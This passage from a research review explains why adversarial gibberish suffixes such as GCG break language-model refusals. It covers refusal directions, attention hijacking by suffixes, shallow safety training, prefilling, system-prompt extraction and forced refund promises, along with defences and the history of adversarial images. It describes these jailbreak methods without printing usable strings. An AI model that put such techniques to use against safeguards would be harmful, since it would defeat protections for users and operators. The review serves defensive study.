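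They propose that models filter out the noise and work out how the remaining words belong together. To test the filtering, they deleted one token at a time and measured how far the model's final internal state moved. Deleting a token from the original sentence usually moved it further than deleting one from the surrounding junk. To test the ordering, they compared the model's internal representations of a garbled passage and the original. These grew more alike as the model processed the question, particularly at words related to the passage. In one case, the useful words came in the order "twice geckos year before last sold Brandon He", and when the researchers converted intermediate states back into tokens, they found fragments such as "He sold".

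These strings still contain words from the sentences they replace. When Duan and colleagues barred the search from using those words, the results were much worse. So it isn't very surprising that a model with a good command of English can recover the message.

A GCG suffix differs from a garbled sentence because the harmful request in front of it is intact and there is no message to recover. If models filter out noise well, they should ignore the suffix and refuse as usual. They often don't, so the suffix must contain something that the filtering doesn't remove. The experiments on garbled sentences don't show what that is.

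### Inputs that safety training may not reach

The other main explanation is that gibberish takes a model out of distribution, meaning that the input is unlike its training data. In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) favour this view of why safety training fails (James Zou, not the Zou who led the work on GCG). They used GCG to build whole prompts of twenty gibberish tokens, with no readable request, that would make a model output a chosen text word for word. They took 200 target texts from each of four sources, including a collection of harmful sentences. For comparison, they also asked the model in plain English to repeat each text.

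The results below are for Llama-2-7B, a model with safety training. The loss is what GCG minimises, averaged over the target's tokens, so a lower loss means the target is more likely.

| Source of target texts | Gibberish prompts that succeeded | Loss after gibberish prompt | Loss after plain instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 40% | 0.60 | 1.90 |
| News headlines | 29% | 0.82 | 1.92 |
| Company emails | 20% | 1.02 | 2.30 |
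| Harmful sentences | 55% | 0.48 | 2.50 |

After a plain instruction, the harmful sentences were the least likely to appear, as one would hope of a safety-trained model, but after gibberish they were the most likely. Cherepanova and Zou conclude that such models may not be properly aligned for out-of-distribution prompts.

They base this mainly on the success rates, which have another possible explanation. Their results show that gibberish prompts work better when the target is short or predictable, and the harmful sentences were among the more predictable texts. The reversal in the losses is harder to explain this way, because the same sentences were the least likely of all after a plain instruction.

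Training can make gibberish prompts less effective, though. Cherepanova and Zou also attacked a version of Llama-2-7B that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget the Harry Potter books. Gibberish prompts drew out facts from the books 36% of the time, down from 66% for the original model, even though the fine-tuning examples presumably looked nothing like these prompts.

The prompts differed from random strings, which usually made the models reply that the message made no sense. The successful prompts were as improbable as random strings, but the order of their tokens was slightly more regular. Prompts aimed at Wikipedia sentences often contained pieces such as "wiki", although the word never appeared in the target sentences. The models had presumably learned to associate "wiki" with that kind of writing.

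Zhao and colleagues present their idea as an alternative to this one, but both could be true. Learned associations could push the model towards a particular response, and safety training could fail to prevent that response because the input is so strange.

### Which tokens do the work

If a gibberish prompt works through learned associations, some of its tokens should matter for reasons that people can understand. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, found strong evidence against the simplest version of this idea. They sampled 100 responses to an ordinary prompt *p\** and searched for a string *p* that made the same responses as likely as possible. They measured the remaining difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

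d(p\* ‖ p) = average of [log P(d | p\*) − log P(d | p)]

The average is over the model's responses *d* to the ordinary prompt, and the result is zero if the two prompts have the same effect. One ordinary prompt was a request to describe how stars form. Given the responses, GPT-4 generated "What leads to the creation of new stars?" as a reconstruction of the prompt. This reconstruction had a divergence of 16.3, compared with 4.4 for the gibberish string. Melamed and colleagues called such strings evil twins.

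The search started from GPT-4's guess, which gave it an advantage, and the twins often kept recognisable pieces of that guess. Across 100 prompts, these twins were closer to the original than GPT-4's guesses 92% of the time. When the search started from arbitrary tokens, the figure was 54%, so gibberish found without GPT-4's help did about as well as a fluent guess.

Even the strange-looking tokens in the gibberish twins seem to matter to the model. Melamed and colleagues replaced single tokens with a placeholder for an unknown word, and this generally weakened the twins more than it weakened ordinary prompts. They had expected the model to respond to a few recognisable words and ignore the rest.

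Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, reached a less pessimistic conclusion with a finer test. They built 208 ten-token strings that made the model Pythia-6.9B continue a text in a particular way. They deleted tokens where they could and tried 10,000 replacements for each remaining token. A single odd placeholder may itself disrupt the output, so trying many replacements is a fairer test of which tokens work in each position.

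In 73.2% of the strings, at least one token could be removed without changing the output, probably because the search had to fill ten places even when fewer tokens would have been enough. Other tokens, which Rakotonirina and colleagues call fillers, could not be removed but could be replaced with almost any other token. Keywords had few substitutes, and these were usually related in meaning, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". The last token mattered most and could almost never be replaced. It usually led naturally into the model's continuation, even when the tokens before it formed pairs that never occurred in the training data.

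Some strings even had parts that worked like parts of a sentence. When the researchers replaced "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in one of them, the continuation changed from the largest city in Arizona to the largest city in Canada. Shuffling the tokens nearly always destroyed the effect, so the strings did not work through keywords alone.

People could partly tell which tokens were important, so the strings were not entirely meaningless to them. The four researchers labelled the tokens themselves after seeing both the string and the output. Tokens they thought important had a median of two substitutes that left the output unchanged, while the others had a median of fifteen. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes a similar result for images. When people had to choose which label a computer would give to an adversarial image, they did well above chance on most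 of the images tested.

Rakotonirina and colleagues then repeated the tests on ordinary English and found similar results. On average, they could delete 61% of the tokens in a natural prompt without changing what the model wrote next, often leaving telegram-like text. If gibberish works through the same mechanisms that process ordinary text, developers can't easily stop the model from responding to gibberish without impairing how it handles ordinary text.

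That inference is weaker for attack strings, because the targets here were harmless sentences and most of the models had no safety training to overcome. Only 27% of the strings for the one instruction-tuned model, OLMo-7B-Instruct, contained an unnecessary token, so on a chatbot the search may have to fit the string more tightly to the model. Changing or deleting one token also broke more than 70% of Cherepanova and Zou's working prompts for chatbots, though a prompt counted as working only if the model reproduced a whole text exactly.

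### Whether a feature will last

If attack strings work through features that models learn from data, Ilyas and colleagues' account predicts that the weakness will persist as long as developers use similar data and do nothing to discourage those features. But developers can discourage them. In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features used by an adversarially trained classifier. Ordinary training on these images produced a classifier that was much harder to fool. Discouraging non-robust features may reduce accuracy, however, since they help to predict labels.

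The evidence that language models share such features is mixed. Melamed and colleagues gave GPT-4 a set of 100 twins found on Vicuna, and 62 of its answers were faithful to the original prompts, by GPT-4's own rating. This result and Duan and colleagues' show that gibberish can affect models that weren't used to find it. But many of the twins contained words from the original text or close to it, so the models may share little more than a knowledge of English. In the Pythia family, whose models differ only in size, twins found on large models worked very well on smaller ones, but those found on small models worked less well on larger ones, so some of what a search finds in a small model seems to be specific to that model.

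A feature can also survive while its effect on refusals disappears. Using suffixes made of vectors, Zhao and colleagues got all four models they tested to answer in verse at least 85% of the time. The same suffixes broke 89.0% of Mistral's refusals and 91.8% of Vicuna's, but only 3.8% of Llama-2's and 5.4% of Llama-3's. All four models had learned to write verse, a skill nobody would want to remove, so the difference probably lies in how well their safety training held up when something else was influencing the response.

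The structure suffix results are less encouraging, because Llama-3-8B was barely more resistant than its predecessor, Llama-2-7B. The suffix broke 93.6% of refusals on the newer model and 99.4% on the older one. The comparison is limited, though, because the researchers fitted a new suffix to each model instead of testing old strings, and they again used vectors.

A bug need not be temporary, as glitch tokens showed. If gibberish works because safety training doesn't cover it, developers could add gibberish to the training. But they could include only a tiny fraction of the 10⁹⁰ possible twenty-token strings, and would have to hope that the model generalised to the rest.

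A version of the photograph experiment could help settle which kind of weakness the suffixes exploit. Researchers would take harmful requests, add suffixes that make an existing chatbot comply, and label them "answer". They would also take harmless requests, add suffixes that make the chatbot refuse, and label them "refuse". They would then train a new model on these examples alone and test it on requests without suffixes. Every training example has the wrong label for its readable text, so a model that relied on that text would answer the harmful requests and refuse the harmless ones. If the new model instead refused the harmful requests and answered the harmless ones, the suffixes would have to contain patterns that also occur in ordinary requests, and other models would probably learn those patterns too. If it didn't, the strings might well exploit quirks of the chatbot used in the search.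 A new model might then be immune to those strings, but a fresh search could still find strings that exploit the new model's own quirks.

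## What the strings do inside the model

Researchers who have a model's weights can record the numbers it computes as it processes a string, change some of them and see whether the model still complies. These experiments can show where in the model a suffix interferes with a refusal, even if nobody can interpret the suffix. If the weakness sits in one small part of the model, developers may be able to repair it.

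### How a request reaches the reply

A model keeps a vector for every token it reads. The vector begins as a representation of that token alone, and each layer in turn adds to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

Each layer has one part that processes each token's vector separately and another, called attention, that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Only attention moves information between tokens. It works through units called heads. At each token, a head assigns a weight to that token and every earlier one, then adds transformed versions of their vectors to the current token's vector in proportion to those weights.

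After the user's message, the chat program inserts a few fixed template tokens that end the message and open the assistant's turn. The model computes the first token of its reply from the residual stream at the last template token. A harmful request can therefore lead to an immediate refusal only if attention carries information about the harm to that position, directly or through tokens in between. A suffix comes after the request, so it doesn't change the vectors at the request's tokens and has to work by changing the computation at later tokens.

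### A direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the sign of a coming refusal in 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. (The "7B" in a model's name means 7 billion.) They averaged each model's vectors over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, at a given layer and template token, and took the difference:

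r = average vector for harmful instructions − average vector for harmless instructions

They did this for every layer and template token, then chose the *r* that best controlled refusals on a separate set of instructions. To test it, they removed that direction from the residual stream at every layer and token:

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

Here *x* is a vector in the residual stream, r̂ is *r* scaled to a length of one, and x · r̂ measures how far *x* points in that direction. After the removal, the models complied with many harmful requests they had refused before. Adding *r* made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for instance, would not list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The removal hardly changed most models' scores on tests of knowledge and arithmetic, so the direction seems fairly specific to refusals.

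It doesn't account for all of them, though. Llama-2-7B normally runs with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer that here includes safety guidelines. With the direction removed, the model complied with 79.9% of test requests without the system prompt but only 22.6% with it. The system prompt made little difference to Qwen 7B.

Arditi and colleagues then examined a single adversarial suffix on Qwen 1.8B Chat. They ran the model on 128 harmful instructions alone, with the suffix, and with random suffixes of the same length. At the last token before the reply, the vectors pointed strongly in the refusal direction both for the instructions alone and with random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix, they pointed in that direction only about as much as they did for harmless instructions.

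Arditi and colleagues traced this to attention. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally put much of their attention on the instruction, which contained the harmful content. When the adversarial suffix was added, they shifted that attention to the suffix. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from one string on one very small model, and the researchers presented it as preliminary.

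They also admitted that they didn't know what the direction stands for. It might represent harm or danger rather than refusal. A suffix that erased the model's representation of harm would in effect make it misclassify the request, whereas one that erased only the refusal would leave that representation in place without the model acting on it. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, summarises a 2025 experiment that supports the second possibility for at least some jailbreaks. The experiment found separate directions for harmfulness, at the end of the user's instruction, and for refusal, at the template tokens. The representation of harm could remain even when a jailbreak suppressed the refusal.

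### More than one direction

Later work has complicated the idea of a single direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of prompts. Some sets contained harmful requests, while others contained requests that were too vague to answer or beyond the model's abilities. The directions were quite different, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

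Adding any of these directions nevertheless had almost the same effect. The model refused more requests of every kind, including harmless ones, and the choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal. Removing the safety direction nearly ended refusals of harmful requests, but refusal rates for vague and impossible requests stayed at roughly 30–50%. Arditi and colleagues' account therefore still looks like a good approximation for harmful requests, at least in the three models of 7 to 9 billion weights that Joad and colleagues tested.

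A good approximation may not be enough for a defence, because a model can stop refusing in other ways. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) reports that pushing a model towards a compliant persona suppresses refusals. The persona direction was nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model, so the push could not simply have cancelled the refusal signal.

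A missing refusal does not guarantee a harmful answer either. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026) reports that one suffix aimed at the refusal direction in Llama-2-7B left 91% of replies without a stock refusal phrase, but a stricter classifier judged only 1% of the replies harmful.

### Tests on 1,200 suffixes

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) tested the attention account on a much larger scale. The study used GCG to make 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2-2B, each for a single harmful request, then tried every suffix on 741 harmful requests, which gave nearly 900,000 prompts. It scored each suffix by its universality, defined as the share of the 741 requests on which it worked. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20–60%.

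One experiment tested how the suffixes acted by taking 1,000 successful attacks and blocking attention from the suffix to one group of later tokens at a time. Blocking attention to the template tokens made nearly every attack fail, while blocking other paths, such as the one to the opening of the reply, did so only occasionally.

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested whether the attack had failed only because the blocked suffix could not produce the affirmative opening. They wrote the opening into the model's reply themselves, a technique called prefilling, and blocked the same path again. For most suffixes, more than 60% of the attacks still failed. Prefilling also worked better on a request with a GCG suffix than on one with a meaningless row of punctuation. The suffixes therefore did more than make the opening likely, although that was all GCG had optimised them for.

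Blocking a path in every layer is a crude test, since it removes most of the suffix's influence on the start of the reply. A second experiment, called patching, is more informative. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 300 pairs of prompts with the same request, one with a suffix that worked and one with a suffix that failed. They ran each failed prompt but replaced the attention output at its template tokens with the output from the successful prompt. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded, although their text had not changed. Replacing the output at the first few tokens of the reply as well raised the success rate only slightly.

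### How a suffix crowds out the request

Ben-Tov and colleagues next measured how much each part of a prompt contributes at the last template token. In any layer, the output of attention there is a vector *Y*, which is the sum of the contributions from all the tokens so far. If Y_T is the contribution of one group of tokens *T*, such as the suffix, the group's dominance score is:

D(T) = (Y_T · Y) / (Y · Y)

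The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two vectors and adding the results. The scores of all the groups add up to 1.

In an invented example with two-number vectors, the request contributes (1, 2), the suffix (3, −1) and everything else (0, −1). The total *Y* is (4, 0), and Y · Y is 16. The request scores (1 × 4 + 2 × 0) / 16 = 0.25, and the suffix scores (3 × 4 − 1 × 0) / 16 = 0.75. The request's second number is its larger one, but the other contributions cancel it, so it adds nothing to the request's score.

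In the real model, Ben-Tov and colleagues compared 100 GCG suffixes with other kinds of added text, including random words, historical facts, formatting instructions and a hand-written jailbreak that forcefully demanded cooperation. Averaged over the upper half of the layers, the GCG suffixes were more than 1.5 times as dominant as the other kinds. When an attack succeeded, the request's own score was very low. In one request about building a bomb, the request's influence began to fade after about the seventh layer, and the suffix dominated from about the fifteenth.

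This is some evidence about whether the strings exploit the same weakness as hand-written jailbreaks. The hand-written text dominated less, so the two kinds of attack differ at least in degree. But searches that started from hand-written jailbreaks began with more dominance, which suggests the effect isn't unique to gibberish.

More universal suffixes also tended to be more dominant. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between universality and dominance was 0.55 in the layer where it was strongest. A correlation of 1 would mean that both measures ranked the suffixes identically. The pattern held even among attempts that all ended in refusal, so dominance was not just a by-product of success. Still, a correlation of 0.55 accounts for only about 30% of the variation in the rankings, leaving most of it unexplained.

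Two interventions provide stronger evidence. When Ben-Tov and colleagues made the search favour suffixes that drew more attention, average universality rose from 11% to 21% on Gemma2-2B and from 2% to 9% on Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 35% to 39% on Qwen2.5-1.5B. They then took the strongest 1% of attention contributions from the user's message to the template tokens and shrank them to a tenth of their size, which did not require knowing which part of the message was the suffix. On attacks chosen to succeed about 60% of the time, the success rate fell to 9% on Gemma2-2B, 16% on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 24% on Llama-3.1-8B. Scores on two general tests fell by at most 2.2 percentage points.

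### Strings placed before the request

Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) found in *Beyond Suffixes* that these strings can also work without crowding the request out of the model's attention. They ran GCG on five models of about 7 billion weights but put the string in front of the request, as a prefix. Prefixes overcame refusals on every model, with success rates from 10% to 83%. They succeeded more often than suffixes on Qwen2.5-7B (60% versus 45%) but less often on Mistral-7B (71% versus 94%). In successful prefix attacks, most layers still gave more attention to the request than to the gibberish.

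The two studies measured different things. Eddoubi and colleagues averaged the attention weights from the opening of the reply, while Ben-Tov and colleagues measured contributions at the last template token. A prefix might also work differently because every token of the request comes after it, so attention can carry its influence into the request's own vectors. Later tokens could then give the request plenty of weight and still receive a distorted version of it. Eddoubi and colleagues found more attention to prefixes in the early layers, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. If the explanation is right, shrinking contributions at the template tokens would miss part of a prefix's effect.

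Larger models may not behave the same way. The largest model in these attention studies has 8 billion weights, and the most detailed results come from one with 2 billion. Arditi and colleagues found their refusal direction in models of up to 72 billion weights, but they studied the effect of a suffix only on the smallest model. They warned that even the direction might not exist in the best commercial models, whose weights outsiders can't examine.

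### A shallow mechanism and shallow training

Ben-Tov and colleagues call the mechanism shallow because it is concentrated in a few tokens just before the reply. Their damping method needs no retraining and reduces performance only slightly, so the weakness may be easy to repair. But they tested it with suffixes found on the unprotected models. An attacker could run a new search against the damped model, and the success of the prefixes suggests that this might find another way to attack it.

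The less hopeful interpretation is that the mechanism is shallow because safety training is. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argued that this training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. If *h* is a harmful answer to a request *x*, and h₁ is its first token, then:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁)

Training can make the product tiny by shrinking only the first factor. As an invented example, suppose training reduces the first token's probability, P(h₁ | x), from 0.5 to 0.0001 and leaves the second factor at 0.8. The probability of the harmful answer then falls from 0.4 to 0.00008. An attack that restores the first token's probability to 0.5 raises the probability of the harmful answer back to 0.4.

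Qi and colleagues found several signs that real models work like this. On harmful answers, a model's predictions before and after safety training differed most in the first few tokens. Models without safety training also became much safer when their replies had to start with a refusal. One of them, Llama-2-7B, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of test requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". Presumably the model had learned from ordinary text that people who begin this way seldom go on to help.

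They also fine-tuned the safety-trained version on 100 harmful examples. Attack success rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after only six weight updates, and the model's predictions again changed most in the first few tokens. In another experiment, they penalised changes to the model's predictions for the first five tokens of the reply. Harmful fine-tuning then raised attack success to only 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty.

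The usual training methods make this outcome likely. People who write example replies don't start with instructions for a bomb and then switch to a refusal. When developers instead reward or penalise the model's own replies, a model that already opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets almost no practice at recovering from one.

To supply that practice, Qi and colleagues built 256 examples in which a reply starts to give harmful help, then stops and refuses. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on these examples alongside ordinary requests. The model's score on a general test of helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The table gives attack success rates before and after this training. HEx-PHI and AdvBench are two collections of harmful requests.

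| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling 5 tokens (HEx-PHI) | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling 40 tokens (HEx-PHI) | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Varying how the program picks tokens (HEx-PHI) | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| GCG (HEx-PHI) | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG (AdvBench) | 65.6% | 19.0% |

The training nearly eliminated prefilling attacks, but on the HEx-PHI requests it only halved the success of GCG. If GCG suffixes worked only by producing an affirmative opening, the training should have stopped them about as well as it stopped prefilling. The difference fits Ben-Tov and colleagues' finding that suffixes still matter once the opening is in place. A suffix that weakens the sign of harm at the start of the reply may also make it harder for the model to recover later.

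Newer work suggests that developers can go further. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used staged training to suppress harmful tokens about three times as strongly as a standard method, an effect that lasted well into the reply. The training also made three models more resistant to prefilling. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) instead inserted, partway through a reply, the template tokens that open the assistant's turn. The model's internal state at those tokens clearly separated harmful text from harmless text. A program could check this state during a reply and stop the model, even if a suffix had prevented a refusal at the start.

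The evidence partly supports both interpretations. Safety training was shallow in the models that Qi and colleagues studied, and a few hundred examples made it noticeably deeper. It is still unclear why GCG kept working on nearly a fifth of requests.

### Whether safety training is the problem

Part of the explanation may be that short strings can control a language model's output quite generally, whether or not a refusal is involved. In *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*, Geiping, Stein and colleagues (2024) used GCG for a wide range of goals, mostly on Llama-2-7B-Chat. One gibberish string made the model output a chosen sequence of digits every time, and the 70B version behaved similarly. The 7B model had refused a plain English request to repeat the same digits, calling them harmful and toxic.

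Other strings made the model reveal its system prompt or write without stopping. In a test where the model acted as a car dealer's customer service agent, one string got it to promise a refund every time, although its instructions repeatedly forbade refunds. Some strings made the model refuse regardless of the text before them, so it is hard to describe the strings' effects as only a failure to refuse.

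These were all chat models, but searches had also found strings that controlled GPT-2 and the Pythia models, which had no chat or safety fine-tuning. Control by gibberish must therefore depend partly on what models learn before anyone trains them to refuse. Shallow fine-tuning might still explain part of the control over chat models, because a model taught to answer politely in conversation might, as with its safety training, keep that habit only as long as nothing disturbs its first few tokens.

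Geiping and colleagues particularly blamed training on computer code and the glitch tokens left in many vocabularies. Many of their strings resembled fragments of code. Some left a bracket open for the model to close in its reply, as though the user's text were still going on. To test how much the choice of tokens mattered, they restricted which tokens the search could use when looking for strings that would reveal system prompts. Strings of ordinary keyboard characters scored 73% on a measure of how much of the hidden text the model repeated. The score fell to 60% when they excluded brackets, full stops and programming keywords, and to 25% when they allowed only English words. Strings without any letters scored 80%.

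Code-like tokens evidently help, but the search worked fairly well without them. Running the same search on a model not trained on code would be a stronger test, because a model trained on code may respond to code-like patterns even when the most obvious tokens are missing.

Safety training can still make a jailbreak easier than other kinds of control. A string that forces a sequence of digits has to determine every token of the output, whereas one that gets past a refusal only has to change one decision, after which the model answers from what it already knows. This fits Zou and colleagues' results on Llama-2, where one GCG suffix overcame refusals on new requests more often than the search could force an exact text. A refusal is easier to suppress when it depends largely on one direction, at a few tokens next to the suffix.

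Repeating Geiping and colleagues' experiments on a model with deeper safety training, such as Qi and colleagues' model, could separate the two causes. If jailbreak strings became much harder to find while strings that force digits or refunds stayed as easy to find, deeper training would have repaired the refusal but left the general weakness in place. The search effort C(M) would then have to be measured separately for each goal, since a high value for jailbreaks would be little evidence of a high value for the others.

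The distinction matters for companies that let a model act on its own. Making a model better at refusing harmful requests wouldn't protect the car dealer, because asking for a refund isn't harmful. Geiping and colleagues doubted that more instructions or better training data would solve the problem.

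## The record of adversarial examples in vision and how far it carries over

Zou and colleagues were pessimistic in 2023 mainly because of the history of adversarial images, which is longer and better measured than that of gibberish strings. Researchers have tested many defences against such images and published the scores. How far that history applies to language models depends on how similar the two problems are.

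### Small changes to photographs

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported that they could make an image classifier err with a change that people could hardly see. They found it by searching for the change that most increased the network's error. The same altered images often fooled other networks, including some trained on different photographs. The researchers therefore argued that the errors were not a random artefact of learning, so the dispute over gibberish strings has a precedent ten years older.

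*Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) described a single faint pattern that would probably make a classifier mislabel almost any photograph it was added to. This is even closer to a suffix that works on many requests, and the pattern also worked on other networks.

An invented example shows how such faint changes can have a large effect. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, here scaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose a classifier multiplies each number by either +0.1 or −0.1, adds up the results and labels the picture a cat if the total is positive. An attacker may change each number by at most 0.03. If the attacker lowers every number that is multiplied by +0.1 and raises the others, each change reduces the total by 0.003, and together they reduce it by about 9. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the total by less than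 0.2. Real networks are more complicated, but an attacker can still use the gradient to work out which way to move each number.

### Training against the worst case

The defence that has lasted longest is adversarial training. Madry and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated it as a contest between an attacker and a developer. The developer looks for the weights θ that make this quantity as small as possible:

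average over (x, y) of [highest value of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over all δ in S]

Here *x* is a picture, *y* is its correct label, f_θ is the network and L is its loss, which is large when the network is wrong. The attacker chooses the change δ from a permitted set S. In the most common test, S contains every change that moves each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, a limit usually written as 8/255.

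The developer first solves the attacker's half of the problem with projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random δ, moves every number a small step in the direction that raises the loss, then cuts back any change that exceeds the limit. After several such steps, the developer trains the network on the altered picture with its correct label. A theorem by the mathematician John Danskin justifies this for smooth functions by showing that adjusting the weights to reduce the loss on the worst δ also lowers the worst-case loss.

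The justification depends on finding the worst δ, or something close to it. If the search stops at a milder one, the developer trains the network against perturbations that are too weak, and a test that uses the same search will overstate the network's robustness. Madry and colleagues' experiments suggested that PGD was good enough for images.

### Defences that did not hold

Many other defences seemed to work because they disrupted the search for errors without removing the errors. Athalye and colleagues (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, described defences that made the gradient useless to an attacker. For example, a program that rounds every colour value before classifying a picture has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so an attacker who follows the gradient gets no guidance, even though many adversarial images may still exist. Athalye and colleagues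 developed three ways around these defences and used them to defeat seven of the nine accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference.

Researchers responded by testing defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still defeated thirteen more published defences, even though the designers had tried to test them this way. No single strategy would have defeated all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated because each defence needs its own carefully adjusted attack.

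Programs that try to detect adversarial images fared no better. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) cites early work in which Carlini and Wagner evaded ten of them.

A certified defence avoids this problem by proving that no permitted change can alter the network's answer for a given picture. Making such a proof possible can greatly reduce the network's accuracy. One certified network from 2020, listed on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, labels only 44.73% of unaltered test pictures correctly, and is proven to answer correctly under any permitted change on 32.24%. Better certified networks may exist, since the leaderboard concentrates on defences without proofs.

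A proof also covers only the changes in S, so an attacker can look for changes outside S that people would not notice. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes Shadow Attack, an attack on certified defences. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, no defence as of 2026 satisfactorily combines provable guarantees, practical robustness and the ability to scale to large models.

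### The scores so far

RobustBench tests most networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and lowers a network's score if someone finds a stronger attack. The table gives the leaderboard's records as of April 2026 for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with changes of up to 8/255.

| Year of the record | Correct on unaltered pictures | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.78% | 0% |
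| 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The 2018 record belongs to Madry and colleagues' method, and later records mostly refine it with larger networks and more training pictures. Networks have improved slowly, and the best one still mislabels more than a quarter of the pictures under attack. The leaderboard also includes many defences that first looked stronger than they were. A 2024 method called MeanSparse seemed to set a record of 75.28%, until a more suitable attack cut its score to 73.10%. Four published defences score below 2%.

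Robust networks also make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks with the best ordinary one, which labels 99.50% of unaltered pictures correctly. The robust networks were 12 percentage points less accurate on average, and even the ten most robust were almost 6 points less accurate. Part of this gap comes from differences in design. For the 41 robust networks that Bunzel could match with an ordinary network of the same design, the average gap was 7.9 points. Robust networks may lose some of this accuracy because they do not use the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described.

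### How far more computing could go

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, set the current record and then estimated how much further the same approach could go. They trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of computer-generated pictures and fitted a formula for the loss. With training pictures as good as real ones, it has this form:

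L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of weights in the network, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. Adding weights and pictures shrinks the first two terms towards zero but leaves E unchanged. Bartoldson and colleagues converted this remaining loss into accuracy and predicted that scores would level off near 90%.

Even matching human performance would be impractical. They estimated that it would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest AI chips then available. Their own best network had taken a little over 10²¹ operations. An extrapolation this long could easily be wrong, and a better training method would change the estimate, but it is still good evidence that making these networks larger will not solve the problem with a practical amount of computation.

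The ceiling exists because some attacks change a picture so much that people mislabel it too. Bartoldson and colleagues asked three people to label the 2,629 altered pictures that had fooled their best network. Assuming these people would have labelled all the remaining pictures correctly, their average score on the whole test would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The researchers classed 727 of the pictures as invalid because they no longer clearly matched their labels. Some of these were just unclear, but for 39% of them, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network. The attack had in effect changed what those pictures showed, but the test still counted the network's answers as errors.

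When Bartoldson and colleagues removed the invalid pictures, the network's score rose from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate rose to 96.46%. The human figure was bound to rise, because the team had identified the invalid pictures partly from people's mistakes. All three people tested were members of that team. Even so, some of the apparent failure to solve the problem seems to come from faults in the test.

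### Whether people are fooled too

If people are also susceptible to adversarial images, the weakness may not be unique to machines. Bartoldson and colleagues describe two studies of this. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues found that images made to fool ordinary networks also fooled people, but only when they had little time to look. In 2023, Gaziv and colleagues found that small changes to high-resolution photographs could fool people, more easily when the attacked network had gone through adversarial training. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), which Elsayed also worked on, reported that subtle changes could influence people's perception.

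People can sometimes recognise shapes in the changes. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) describes averaging the changes that different networks produced for the same picture. This largely cancelled out the noise, and in one case it revealed features of a frog.

It is more doubtful that people can guess how a network will label an adversarial image. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reported that people's guesses reliably agreed with a network's labels, even for images that looked like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that the agreement was weak and varied a lot between people and images. Agreement fell almost to chance when the experimenters controlled the choice of images and answer options. People may have been making educated guesses from superficial clues such as colour.

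This evidence weakens the claim that only machines make such errors, but the difference in degree is still large. A change too faint to bother most people can reduce an ordinary classifier's accuracy from about 95% to zero. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because nobody can compute a gradient through a person's brain. People have been tested only with transferred attacks, using images made to fool networks. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that their figures don't show how well people would do under direct attack.

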